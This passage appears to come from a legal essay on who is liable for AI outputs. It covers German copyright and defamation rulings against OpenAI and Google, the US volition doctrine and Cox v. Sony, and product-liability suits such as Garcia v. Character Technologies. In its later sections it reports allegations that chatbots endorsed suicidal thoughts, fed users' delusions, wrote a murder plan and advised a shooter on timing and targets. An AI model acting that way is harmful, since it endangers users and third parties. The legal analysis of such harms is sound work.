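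The Berlin and Munich rulings are easier to reconcile than some commentary suggests. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* treats them as contradictory, and SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) finds essentially the same question in both. But the Berlin court was applying a narrow definition from trade mark law. The websites in its case had compared the perfumes, so the perfume company could at least try suing the sellers. The Munich publisher had no such option, because none of the linked pages mentioned its supposed connection to the dubious companies. The perfume company had also made clear that it was not accusing Google of ignoring a complaint.

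The courts disagree about control. The Munich judges stressed that only Google can influence the algorithms, and the Berlin judges that Google does not steer the text. Both are accurate, because Google's engineers design the system but nobody at Google chooses the individual sentences. A court that looks at the design will tend to find that the company acted, while one that looks at a particular sentence will tend to find that it did not.

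*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) calls the falsehood about the publisher ordinary and the court's theory of liability far from ordinary. The companies' strongest objection to both Munich rulings is that they cannot fully comply. In *OpenAI*, the court accepted that researchers have found no complete way to stop models from reproducing training data. Google had changed the overview by the time of the hearing, but the court still saw a risk of repetition, partly because Google could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the same statements again. Google's lawyers also suggested that liability would make AI in search impossible, but offered no evidence.

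### An order to stop and an order to pay

The court could order Google to stop without finding it at fault, because German injunctions of this kind require an unlawful interference and a risk of repetition, but not negligence or intent. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation of the order. To win damages for lost sales, the publisher will generally have to prove at least negligence.

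The court in GEMA has already taken this further step, declaring OpenAI liable for damages because it had been at least negligent. The amount will be worked out once OpenAI discloses its figures. OpenAI had known about memorisation since 2021, when researchers, including one of its own employees, reported finding more than 600 word-for-word samples of training data in the outputs of its GPT-2 model. The court did not accept unsettled law as an excuse, because OpenAI had to allow for the possibility that it would lose.

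In *Walters*, the judge refused to infer negligence from OpenAI's general knowledge that its chatbot makes mistakes. The Munich court did infer negligence from general knowledge of memorisation, but German copyright law sets a particularly strict standard of care. A judge in a case about an explosion or a poisoning would not have to apply that standard.

An injunction against repeating the act would be of little use to survivors of a catastrophe. To get compensation, they would still have to prove fault or rely on a law that does not require it, such as the EU's new Product Liability Directive, even if a German court treated the output as the developer's own act. An injunction could be more useful before any harm occurs, because the German rule also covers people whose conduct gives reason to fear an interference. But a resident who feared that a model might help to poison the water supply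 would struggle to show a specific enough threat.

### Whether the lyrics case influenced the scam case

The AI Overviews judgment does not cite *GEMA v. OpenAI*, although the same court had issued it six months earlier. On attribution, it relies mainly on the Federal Court of Justice's rulings on search engines and autocomplete, and on the EU AI Act's definition of a provider. So there is no direct evidence that a copyright rule spread to the law of reputation. Different chambers decided the two cases, though the judges in the later one may have read the earlier ruling without citing it. If they did not, their agreement is better evidence for the rule than courts copying one another would be. *Suno* adds less, because the chamber that decided *OpenAI* also decided *Suno* and largely repeated its own reasoning.

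Neither ruling is final. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists that case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich, though GEMA can enforce the injunction in the meantime if it puts up security. The European Audiovisual Observatory points to a Hungarian case, C-250/25, that raises related copyright questions before the EU's Court of Justice, whose interpretation of EU law German courts must follow. The Munich judges in the GEMA case declined to refer questions to that court because they had no doubts about the answers. Google said in June 2026 that it would appeal the ruling against it, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*.

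The appeal judges may also have to consider what counts as control when one company builds a model and another offers it. OpenAI and Google did both, so the Munich judges could cite training and design as well as the decision to offer the AI to users. In the nurse example, the developer trained the model, and a separate screening company offered the chatbot to landlords without any say in the training. The lyrics ruling emphasises training data and architecture, which supports treating the output as the developer's act. The AI Overviews ruling supports treating it as the act of whichever company presents the answer as part of its own service, but it also relies on that company's influence over the algorithms, which the screening company does not have.

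## Cox v. Sony and who makes an infringing copy

The Munich judges in the lyrics case held that a user who merely triggers a copy with a prompt has not made it. American copyright law leans toward treating the user as the one who made the copy. A company infringes directly only if it supplied the volitional conduct, and in the leading appeal on automated copying, the customer supplied it by pressing a button. The company can still face secondary liability for the customer's infringement, but the Supreme Court sharply narrowed that liability in *Cox v. Sony* in March 2026. An AI company that wins on both points could owe a copyright owner nothing for a model's outputs, even if it knew about them.

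### The customer who pressed the button

The volition requirement comes from *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom*, a 1995 decision by a federal trial judge in California. Dennis Erlich, a former Scientology minister, had posted writings by the church's founder to an online discussion group, and the computers of an internet provider called Netcom automatically stored and relayed them. Copyright liability is strict, so a defendant can infringe without knowing or intending it. Read literally, that rule made infringers of Netcom and every other company whose computers had relayed the posts. The judge avoided this result by requiring "some element of volition or causation" (quoted in the National Law Review), which was missing because Netcom had only run a system that somebody else used to make copies.

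However, the judge left for trial whether Netcom had contributed to the infringement by carrying on after the copyright holders warned it about Erlich.

*Cartoon Network v. Cablevision* (2008) stated the rule in a form that helps AI companies. Cablevision, a cable company, planned a video recorder that would store customers' recordings on the company's computers instead of in a box at home. Television and film companies sued, and the Second Circuit held that the customer, not Cablevision, made each copy. Cablevision chose the channels and had designed the system to copy television programmes, but the court considered this too remote from the copying itself to make Cablevision the one who copied.

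The court distinguished between asking an employee to make a copy, where the employee acts, and giving a command to a machine that carries it out automatically, where only the customer acts. A language model does not fit neatly into either case, because no employee produces its output, but the output depends on far more than the customer's command.

*Cablevision* is also a narrow decision. The parties had agreed to litigate only direct infringement, and the court thought much of the evidence was better suited to a claim that Cablevision had contributed to its customers' infringement. The court left open whether a company could contribute so much to a copy made by someone else that it would be directly liable for it.

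The Supreme Court left the matter unsettled in *ABC v. Aereo* (2014). Aereo assigned each subscriber a tiny antenna and streamed broadcast television from it on request, so it argued that the subscribers were transmitting programmes to themselves. Six justices held that Aereo itself was performing the programmes, mainly because it closely resembled the cable systems that Congress had brought under the Copyright Act in 1976. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, would have applied the volition test and ruled for Aereo on direct infringement, because the subscribers chose what to watch. The majority barely discussed that test and put off questions about cloud storage, so lower courts continued to require volition.

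### Perplexity's defence

Perplexity runs what it calls an answer engine, which searches the web for pages relevant to a question, feeds them to a language model and returns a written answer with links. The New York Times and the Chicago Tribune sued the company in December 2025. Garhart (2026) observes in *Is Perplexity’s ‘no volition’ copyright strategy a clever legal shield* that most AI defendants have relied on fair use, the defence that permits some unlicensed copying. But Perplexity argues that it did not make the copies in the answers.

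Perplexity's *Consolidated Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant’s Motions to Dismiss* (2026) rests this argument mainly on *Cablevision*. It argues that the user presses the button by typing a prompt and that everything after that is automatic. Many of the publishers' own examples help Perplexity here, because they came from prompts that asked for "the contents" of a particular article or for its first five paragraphs. Perplexity suspects that the publishers or their lawyers typed them. Out of the millions of works it is accused of infringing, Perplexity counts only eleven for which the publishers gave both a registered copyright and a specific output.

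The motion leaves alone the publishers' other main copyright claim, that Perplexity's crawlers copied their articles to feed the system. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Asks Judge to Ax User Infringement Claim in AI Suit* (2025) reports the same defence against Encyclopaedia Britannica, and Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit* reports it against CNN. (Amazon's suit against Perplexity concerns a different product, a software agent that shops for users.)

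The publishers argue that Perplexity does much more than own a machine. In its complaint, The New York Times accuses the company of crawling and copying articles, then repackaging them in answers that are often nearly word for word. Cablevision's customers chose the programme, whereas someone who asks Perplexity about yesterday's election chooses only the subject and leaves Perplexity's software to select the article. Perplexity's own brief cites a 2016 case, *EMI v. MP3tunes*, in which the Second Circuit found volitional conduct because a system had retrieved copyrighted material that no user had specifically requested.

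Film studios similarly contend that the image generator Midjourney itself makes the infringing pictures. Sterne Kessler's *The Media Empire Strikes Back* reproduces an example from their complaint in which the whole prompt was "Superhero fight scene".

*Cablevision* fits well when a user asks for the text of a named article, but badly when a vague request brings back a protected work, because in the second case the company's system chose the work and the user may not know it exists. A court could distinguish these cases without treating either the user or the company as the maker of every output.

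Perplexity's motion still appears to be undecided, and the other 2026 rulings do not directly address who makes the copy. In *Disney v. MiniMax*, Judge Stanley Blumenfeld refused in May to dismiss direct infringement claims over Hailuo AI, an image and short-video generator. The studios had alleged that its outputs contained details "beyond what was specified in the prompt", which supports treating the company as the maker of the copies. But Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) does not mention any discussion of volition.

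A federal judge did treat Perplexity as a direct actor in a case described in Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). Reddit alleges that Perplexity used another company's tool to get past the system Google uses to block automated searches. The judge found it plausible that Perplexity itself circumvented that system, because it set the parameters and ran the queries. The law treats circumvention separately from copying, so the ruling does not decide who copies an article. It is still an awkward precedent for Perplexity's argument that only its users act.

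The companies cannot avoid liability for infringement on the ground that an AI system's output has no human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court in Washington held that a picture could not be registered with an AI system as its author, because the Copyright Act requires a human one. But a picture with no author can still be a copy of someone else's picture, and someone can be liable for making that copy.

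### The billion-dollar verdict

If users make the copies, the copyright owner has to rely on secondary liability, which takes two forms in US copyright law. Vicarious liability applies to a company that profits directly from infringement it has the right and ability to stop. Contributory infringement applies to a company that helps or encourages the infringer, and the court in *Cox* decided how much help makes a company liable.

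Cox Communications sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony and other music companies hired a firm to trace illegal file sharing, and over roughly two years the firm sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying the connections involved. Cox sent warnings and suspended some connections, and a subscriber risked losing service after thirteen notices. According to Sony, Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its system had ended 98% of the infringement identified.

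A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. The Fourth Circuit, which had decided *Zeran*, rejected vicarious liability and sent the damages back for reconsideration, but upheld the finding of contributory infringement. In its view, a company was liable if it supplied a product knowing that the recipient would use it to infringe.

The Supreme Court reversed on March 25, 2026. Justice Thomas wrote for seven justices in the opinion republished by FindLaw, which holds that a service provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use the service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent in only two ways:

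- **Inducement.** The company actively encouraged infringement through specific acts. Grokster, which distributed file-sharing software, lost in the Supreme Court in 2005 because it had promoted the software as a tool for infringement.
- **A service tailored to infringement.** The service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Sony itself had won on this point in 1984, when film studios sued it over the Betamax video recorder, because owners could lawfully record a programme to watch later.

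Internet access has many lawful uses, and Cox had discouraged infringement, though half-heartedly. It was not liable just because it knew some subscribers would infringe and didn't do enough about them. Professor Tyler Ochoa notes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seemingly rejected the older standard of "knowledge plus material contribution", which the Second Circuit had used since 1971.

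The majority reasoned mainly that the Copyright Act does not mention secondary liability, and that Congress usually says so expressly when it wants to create such liability. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that the Court therefore considered only the forms of contributory infringement it had already recognised.

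Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but disagreed with limiting liability to two grounds. She thought earlier cases had left room for other common-law theories, such as aiding and abetting, under which knowledge can sometimes prove intent. Her example is a person who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody. Cox's knowledge was too vague to prove intent, because a notice identified the connection of a household or a university but not the person who had used it.

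She also objected that the majority had in effect nullified the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which protects internet providers from secondary liability if they have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. Under the new rule, providers have little need for that protection, as Cox's lawyer conceded at the hearing.

An AI company may know much more than Cox did, since it can have the name on the account and the text of every request and answer. Under Sotomayor's approach, that knowledge might prove that the company intended to help a particular user infringe. Under the majority's rule, it does not make the company liable unless the company encouraged the infringement or built a service with no substantial lawful use, and a general-purpose chatbot has many lawful uses.

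### What remains when both rules apply

Suppose a man asks a chatbot every morning for the full text of a newspaper's main story, and the chatbot supplies it. The newspaper complains to the chatbot company, which does nothing. If *Cablevision* governs, the man makes the copies, so the company is not a direct infringer. The company's knowledge and inaction also do not make it a contributory infringer if *Cox* governs. The newspaper can sue the man, but the majority in *Cox* acknowledged that suing individuals "does little to stem the tide".

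This gap is largely due to the order of the cases. The judges in *Netcom* and *Cablevision* excused the machine's owner from direct liability when copyright holders could still bring a separate claim based on knowledge. *Cox* largely removed that claim without reconsidering the earlier rule. No judge has had to decide that a company should not be liable when it knows its system is making copies, but the rulings together may produce that result. Hathaway's account of sequencing describes the same process.

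Vicarious liability may fill part of the gap. An AI company can filter its outputs, so plaintiffs can fairly easily show that it is able to stop the infringement. It is harder to show that the company profits from the infringement. The Fourth Circuit ruled for Cox on this point because subscribers paid a flat fee whatever they did online, and Perplexity makes a similar argument about its subscriptions.

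A secondary claim also requires that someone directly infringed. In 2025 a judge dismissed music publishers' secondary claims against Anthropic because the publishers had pointed only to unidentified users who might ask for lyrics, but the judge allowed them to try again, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). A publisher can hardly meet the requirement by having its own lawyers type the prompt, since copyright owners do not infringe their own rights.

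*Cox* has already changed what plaintiffs are willing to argue. Loeb & Loeb's *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025) describes a ruling that let newspapers pursue contributory infringement claims against OpenAI and Microsoft for building and training models that could reproduce their articles. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026) reports that after *Cox*, OpenAI asked for judgment on the claim against it, and the Times dropped that claim. The same site's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) reports that in August, Judge Sidney Stein refused to let the Times and the Daily News add new contributory theories because they had not shown good cause for amending their complaints.

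So the original claim against OpenAI ended without a judge deciding that *Cox* barred it. This is the selection effect Schauer described. Disney and Warner Bros. have not dropped their claims against Midjourney, which asked for judgment on the same ground in July (MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026) summarises the motion).

Other trial judges quickly found reasons not to apply *Cox*. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) describes a ruling in *Grecco v. Twitter* issued six days after the Supreme Court's decision. A photographer had sent Twitter more than 100 notices about copied pictures, which Twitter allegedly ignored. The judge let the claims proceed and distinguished *Cox* in a footnote because Cox Communications had at least tried to discourage infringement. This distinction is hard to reconcile with the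 Supreme Court majority's statement that knowledge and insufficient action are not enough for liability, so it may not survive an appeal.

*Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, decided in May, gives plaintiffs a stronger argument. Authors alleged that the chipmaker NVIDIA had included scripts in its AI development toolkit that downloaded and prepared a dataset containing pirated books. NVIDIA replied that the toolkit had many lawful uses. The judge considered the scripts separately from the rest of the toolkit and found it plausible that they had no lawful use. Whether a service is "tailored to infringement" can therefore depend on whether the judge considers the whole service or a single feature. For example, a feature for getting around paywalls might have few lawful uses even though the chatbot that includes it has many.

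In *MiniMax*, the studios' secondary claims survived because the company had allegedly used their characters to advertise its video generator. That is clearly consistent with *Cox*, because the alleged advertising encouraged infringement.

How far *Cox* protects AI companies is still unsettled. Ritti and Whitford (2026) report in *Cox ruling in US clouds contributory infringement claims against AI companies* that the Copyright Alliance, which supported Sony, reads the decision as covering only internet providers that do not themselves copy, distribute or host infringing material. The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to make it harder to win cases against companies whose tools some people use to infringe. The facts of *Cox* support the Alliance's reading, but the holding refers to any "provider of a service", and lower courts usually follow the Supreme Court's broad wording.

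### From a nightclub attack to copied songs

Courts can apply rules about helping wrongdoers to cases very different from the ones that produced them, as *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) shows. On January 1, 2017, an Islamic State gunman killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding and abetting terrorism, alleging that the companies knew Islamic State was using their platforms and did too little to stop it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. Justice Thomas, who later wrote *Cox*, explained that an aider must consciously and culpably take part in the wrong. The companies had offered Islamic State the same service as everybody else, and failing to remove the group was not enough to make them liable.

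The test came from *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), in which a court held a woman liable for a killing during a burglary because she had kept the burglar's books and helped him dispose of stolen goods. The law applied to a massacre therefore came from a case about one murder, but Congress made that connection deliberately when it created the right to sue and told judges to start from *Halberstam*.

The Supreme Court relied on *Taamneh* outside terrorism law in 2025, when it rejected Mexico's suit against American gun makers. Sotomayor used both decisions in her concurrence in *Cox*, a music piracy case, but a concurrence is not binding. According to Sotomayor, the majority cited only the Betamax and *Grokster* cases when it limited the ways of proving intent to two, so that limit does not rest on terrorism law. *Cox* and *Taamneh* still reach similar results, since both protect a company that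 serves the general public and fails to stop some people from abusing the service.

There is less sign so far of courts applying *Cox* outside copyright. The early rulings that Frankfurt Kurnit collected are all copyright cases. But a lawyer defending a developer accused of aiding an attack has an obvious reason to cite *Cox*, and the judge would have to decide whether its reasoning applies.

Much of the majority's reasoning does not carry over to state tort law. The majority was reluctant to add secondary liability to a federal statute that doesn't mention it, whereas state courts built most of tort law themselves and don't need Congress's permission to develop it. The majority's parallel was also with a statute. Patently-O's *Knowledge Isn't Enough* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court has for decades modelled contributory copyright infringement on the Patent Act, which spells out inducement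 and the supply of specially made parts. The Court also has no authority to rewrite a state's negligence law. A family suing a developer for negligence would not have to show that the developer intended to help anyone cause harm.

The volition requirement has a similar limit. The judge in *Netcom* needed it because strict liability would otherwise have applied to every company whose computers handled the file. Negligence law already excuses people who took reasonable care, so it has less need for a volition requirement. Product liability can also be strict, but it attaches to the sale of a defective product, so it does not depend on whose act directly triggered the harm.

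These barriers are weaker than they look, however. The Copyright Act does not contain the word "volition". Judges derived the requirement from general ideas about causation, and Perplexity, in its brief, already moves from volition to "proximate cause", a term from tort law. Judges also borrowed from patent law when they could have kept the two statutes separate. Later defendants can quote the statement in *Cox* that a company is not liable for "merely providing a service to the general public" with knowledge that some people will misuse it. That statement is about copyright infringement, but a lawyer could easily present it as a general principle about chatbots.

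Aiding-and-abetting claims are the most exposed to *Cox*, because they too depend on an intent to help. *Taamneh* already gives developers most of the protection they would want from *Cox* against these claims. But *Taamneh*, as Sotomayor reads it, lets a court infer intent from sufficiently specific knowledge, while *Cox* does not. Applying *Cox* would therefore matter most where the company had watched one identified user prepare an attack.

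## Garcia v. Character Technologies: the chatbot as a product

In a product liability case, the injured person has to show only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, not who made a particular output. Families of people who died after long conversations with chatbots have therefore focused on how companies built the chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let such a claim over a fourteen-year-old boy's suicide proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Deaths like his are grave but individual harms. Some newer suits concern users who killed other people.

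The companies reply that a chatbot produces words, and that words are not products. One of their best authorities is a case about mushrooms.

### The mushroom guide

In 1988 two enthusiasts picked and ate wild mushrooms identified with the help of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued Putnam, the book's American publisher, alleging that the book misdescribed the most deadly species. Putnam won on summary judgment, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit affirmed in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991).

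The readers' main claim was strict product liability, under which a seller pays for harm from a defective product even if it took all possible care. The court distinguished a book's paper and print, which may be a product, from its ideas and expression, which are not. It accepted that strict liability discourages some innovation in ordinary goods, but thought losing new ideas would be far worse. The negligence claim failed too, because a publisher has no duty to check the facts in its books.

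The readers' stronger argument was that several courts had treated aeronautical charts as products. The judges replied that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, while the encyclopedia was more like a book on how to use a compass. They added that software that fails to do what it was designed to do "may be another" such tool. The case didn't involve software, so the remark was dictum, but plaintiffs can still quote it.

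*Winter* helps AI companies because a chatbot's answer is made of words. An answer that wrongly identifies a mushroom as edible looks more like a page of the encyclopedia than like a compass. But two British authors wrote the encyclopedia, and Putnam did not edit it. The court was protecting a publisher that brought other people's ideas to the public. A company that wants the same protection for a chatbot's answer has to explain whose ideas it is publishing.

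The ruling also has less force than its fame suggests, because the Ninth Circuit was applying California law and California's courts may disagree with it.

### Separating the app from its conversations

Sewell Setzer III started using Character.AI in April 2023. The app offers chatbots that play characters, and until August 2024 it was rated for ages twelve and over. Sewell talked mainly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, sometimes sexually, and wrote in his journal that he had fallen in love with one of them. He withdrew from his family and left the school basketball team. His therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with the chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

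In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida had to assume that these allegations were true when she ruled on the motions to dismiss. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the companies had not directed their conduct at Garcia herself. The claims for product liability, failure to warn, negligence, deceptive trade practices and unjust enrichment survived, as did a claim under a Florida statute against exposing children to sexual conduct online.

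Conway accepted that ideas are generally not products, citing cases about video games and *Dungeons & Dragons*. But courts distinguish ideas from the thing that delivers them. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a person hit by a Lyft driver claimed the company's app had distracted the driver. A Florida trial judge treated the app as a product because the complaint was not about any idea the app expressed.

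Garcia's complaint challenged both the app's content and its design. She objected to what the characters wrote about sex and suicide. She also objected that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and gave its characters human mannerisms. Judge Conway held that the app was a product "so far as" the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it.

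A judge can assess an age check without reading the conversations. The human mannerisms are harder to classify because they were largely words, such as "Uhm" or a character's insistence that it was a real person. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". Taken literally, this reasoning could turn almost any complaint about a chatbot's words into a complaint about its design, since training and programming affect every sentence.

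Conway could have given a better reason to treat chatbots differently from books. Putnam could not withhold a chapter from one reader who seemed to be in danger, but a chatbot company can build a system that refuses a request, ends a conversation or directs the user to help, and a jury can ask whether it should have done so.

Judge Carolyn Kuhl made a similar distinction in the California suit over social media addiction. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, she let the jury treat Meta's algorithmic design as the company's own conduct rather than as publishing other people's speech. The plaintiff won in March 2026.

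### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims. In its motion, which AEI quotes, the company pointed out that courts had long dismissed negligence and product claims against media companies over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a child to suicide.

The company relied on its users' right to receive speech. Conway allowed this, much as the Supreme Court once allowed a beer seller to argue for the rights of young men who wanted to buy beer. She noted that the chatbot had no rights to assert because it is not a person.

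The company still had to show that the output was speech. It compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but Conway wrote that it had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which Barrett asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. Conway concluded that she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the output was speech.

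She therefore left the question open, and the company could have returned to it with evidence. The free-speech group FIRE wanted an appeal court to decide it at once. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) raised the worry about lock-in on the defendants' side, arguing that the first cases on a new speech technology have an "outsized and long-lasting impact". A defendant needs permission to appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, and Conway denied it in July 2025.

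FIRE's case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls her analysis cursory. The criticism has some force. People read chatbots' answers for the ideas in them, and a law forbidding chatbots to criticise the president would surely raise a free-speech problem, whether or not a human had chosen each word. Barrett was also discussing the removal of posts, which differs from holding a conversation.

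Even if a chatbot's output is speech, the company can still be liable for it, just as speakers can be liable for defamation. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), relatives of three murder victims sued the publisher of a manual for contract killers that the murderer had followed. The Fourth Circuit held that the First Amendment did not protect the publisher from a claim for aiding and abetting. But the publisher had conceded, for purposes of the motion, that it intended criminals to use the book, and an AI developer is unlikely to make a similar concession.

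### Google as the supplier

Character Technologies, not Google, ran Character.AI. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked on a language model called LaMDA at Google, which refused to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left in 2021 to start the company. Google later supplied it with computing power and, in a $2.7 billion deal in August 2024, obtained a licence to its model and rehired both founders.

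Garcia argued first that Google had made a component of the app. Florida law holds a component maker liable if its part was defective and caused the harm, or if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the finished product and the integration created the defect. Garcia alleged that Google had built the underlying model, contributed intellectual property, and provided chips without which the app could not have existed. Conway let the claim proceed on these allegations, though she said that Character Technologies' use of technology similar to what Google had made public would not have been enough.

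Garcia's second theory was that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies, a claim that requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial assistance. Google's employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a language model's text. Conway thought Google's internal research could support an inference that it knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. That inference is generous, because Google could have known the risks of its own unreleased model without knowing the defects in another company's app.

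She distinguished *Twitter v. Taamneh* because Twitter had treated Islamic State like any other user, while Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies. A developer that rents the same model to thousands of companies on standard terms looks more like Twitter. The component theory is therefore the greater risk for most developers. In the nurse example, the developer supplies the most important component of the screening company's chatbot, even if the developer has never heard of the landlord.

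In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey (2024) supports holding such suppliers liable. She also relies on *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), where the Supreme Court held that makers of bare-metal equipment could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that others added later. She suggests that a developer may likewise have to warn or build safeguards if it learns that users are retraining its image generator on child abuse material. The analogy is a stretch, because *DeVries* was a maritime case about equipment that needed the added parts, while an image generator works without abusive retraining.

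### A settlement and an order that lawyers still cite

In January 2026 Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court considered whether it was a product. Conway's order still stands, but only as persuasive authority.

Lawyers already describe the order more broadly than Conway wrote it. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) reports that the court treated the chatbot app as a product, but doesn't mention that Conway excluded the ideas and expressions within the app. The summary is accurate, but a judge who relied on it would miss the limit that matters most to a company defending its chatbot's words.

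In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman predicted that the ruling would encourage more suits. He also thought early victories like this one might give plaintiffs false hope.

### The suits against OpenAI

In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI before the San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about self-harm, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

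The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at sixteen, filed the best-known of the California suits. Like Garcia, they focus on the system's safeguards, including whether ChatGPT should have responded differently to signs of a crisis.

According to McGuireWoods (2025), plaintiffs in the California suits argue that ChatGPT's design was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and because its risks outweighed its benefits when OpenAI could have adopted a safer design. Their examples of safer designs include a version that ends conversations about self-harm and one that reliably refers users to human help. A plaintiff who identifies such an alternative need not explain why the model produced a particular sentence. This partly answers the objection, reported by the National Law Review, that nobody can trace an output to a specific piece of programming.

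OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service". If a court agrees, strict product liability probably won't apply, and the plaintiffs will have to prove that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. The National Law Review calls the question potentially "dispositive", but negligence claims could survive a ruling that ChatGPT is a service. No judge in the coordinated cases appears to have ruled on this yet.

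The service label has drawbacks for OpenAI. A California court quoted by Sharkey defined a service as "direct human action or human performance", and no human writes ChatGPT's answers. Calling ChatGPT a service also makes it easier to compare with professionals. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, filed in Illinois in March 2026, an insurer accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence because a woman in a dispute with the insurer used ChatGPT to prepare court filings.

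Sharkey would drop the traditional distinction. She thinks courts should allow a product claim when it concerns a risk of grave and widespread harm, and that AI's capacity to cause harm on a massive scale justifies treating it as a product. Her approach would favour the victims of a catastrophe, but it would make the classification depend on how much harm a thing can do, and a badly made chair is a product even if it can injure only one person. The EU avoids the problem with a directive that expressly treats software as a product.

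In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General also joined the litigation, with a *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. It opens with "Not so", a reply to OpenAI's web page on ChatGPT's parental controls. A claim that OpenAI misdescribed its chatbot raises no difficulty about attribution, because what the company publishes about its product is plainly its own act.

### When the user harms someone else

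In most of these cases the person who died was the user, but a federal suit in California concerns a user, Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. ChatGPT had allegedly told him that she was spying on him and had tried to kill him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Judge Seeborg, who also decided *Bouck v. Meta*, refused in April to dismiss or pause the suit in favour of related state cases. He was deciding which court should hear the claims and did not rule on whether ChatGPT was defective.

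In a newer suit, summarised in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote her a "personalized plan" to murder him.

The shooting at Florida State University is closer to the kind of attack that could kill dozens of people. On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, ChatGPT advised the accused, student Phoenix Ikner, on guns and ammunition and on when and where he would find the most potential victims. PBS reports that, according to authorities, he also learned from ChatGPT that an attack would get more attention if it involved children.

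Vandana Joshi, the widow of Tiru Chabba, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. Reese Gourley, a survivor of the FSU shooting, filed another suit in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*). OpenAI denies wrongdoing. Florida's attorney general had already opened a criminal investigation into the company.

OpenAI's defence, that it could not have known of the plan and had no duty to warn anyone, has a firm basis. American law does not usually require a company to protect strangers from someone else's crime. If every alarming conversation created a duty to warn, OpenAI would have to monitor millions of people and report many who were writing fiction or venting anger.

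Joshi contends that OpenAI "knew this would happen" because it had happened before. The complaint quoted by CyberScoop calls ChatGPT's unsafe condition "a substantial factor in causing the harm". This presents OpenAI as a company that released a dangerous product rather than a bystander that failed to call the police. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she also argues the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct.

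Florida's law on duty helps her. In *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), the Florida Supreme Court held that a duty arises whenever someone's activity "creates a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others". Conway applied this rule in *Garcia* even though Character Technologies did not have custody of Sewell, the usual basis for a duty to prevent a suicide. She found it enough that the companies allegedly knew of the app's dangers and could control them. *McCain* binds the judge in the shooting case, though Conway's order does not. OpenAI's ignorance of this particular plan may therefore matter less to duty than to causation, which depends on whether it could foresee the specific injury.

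### A crime as a superseding cause

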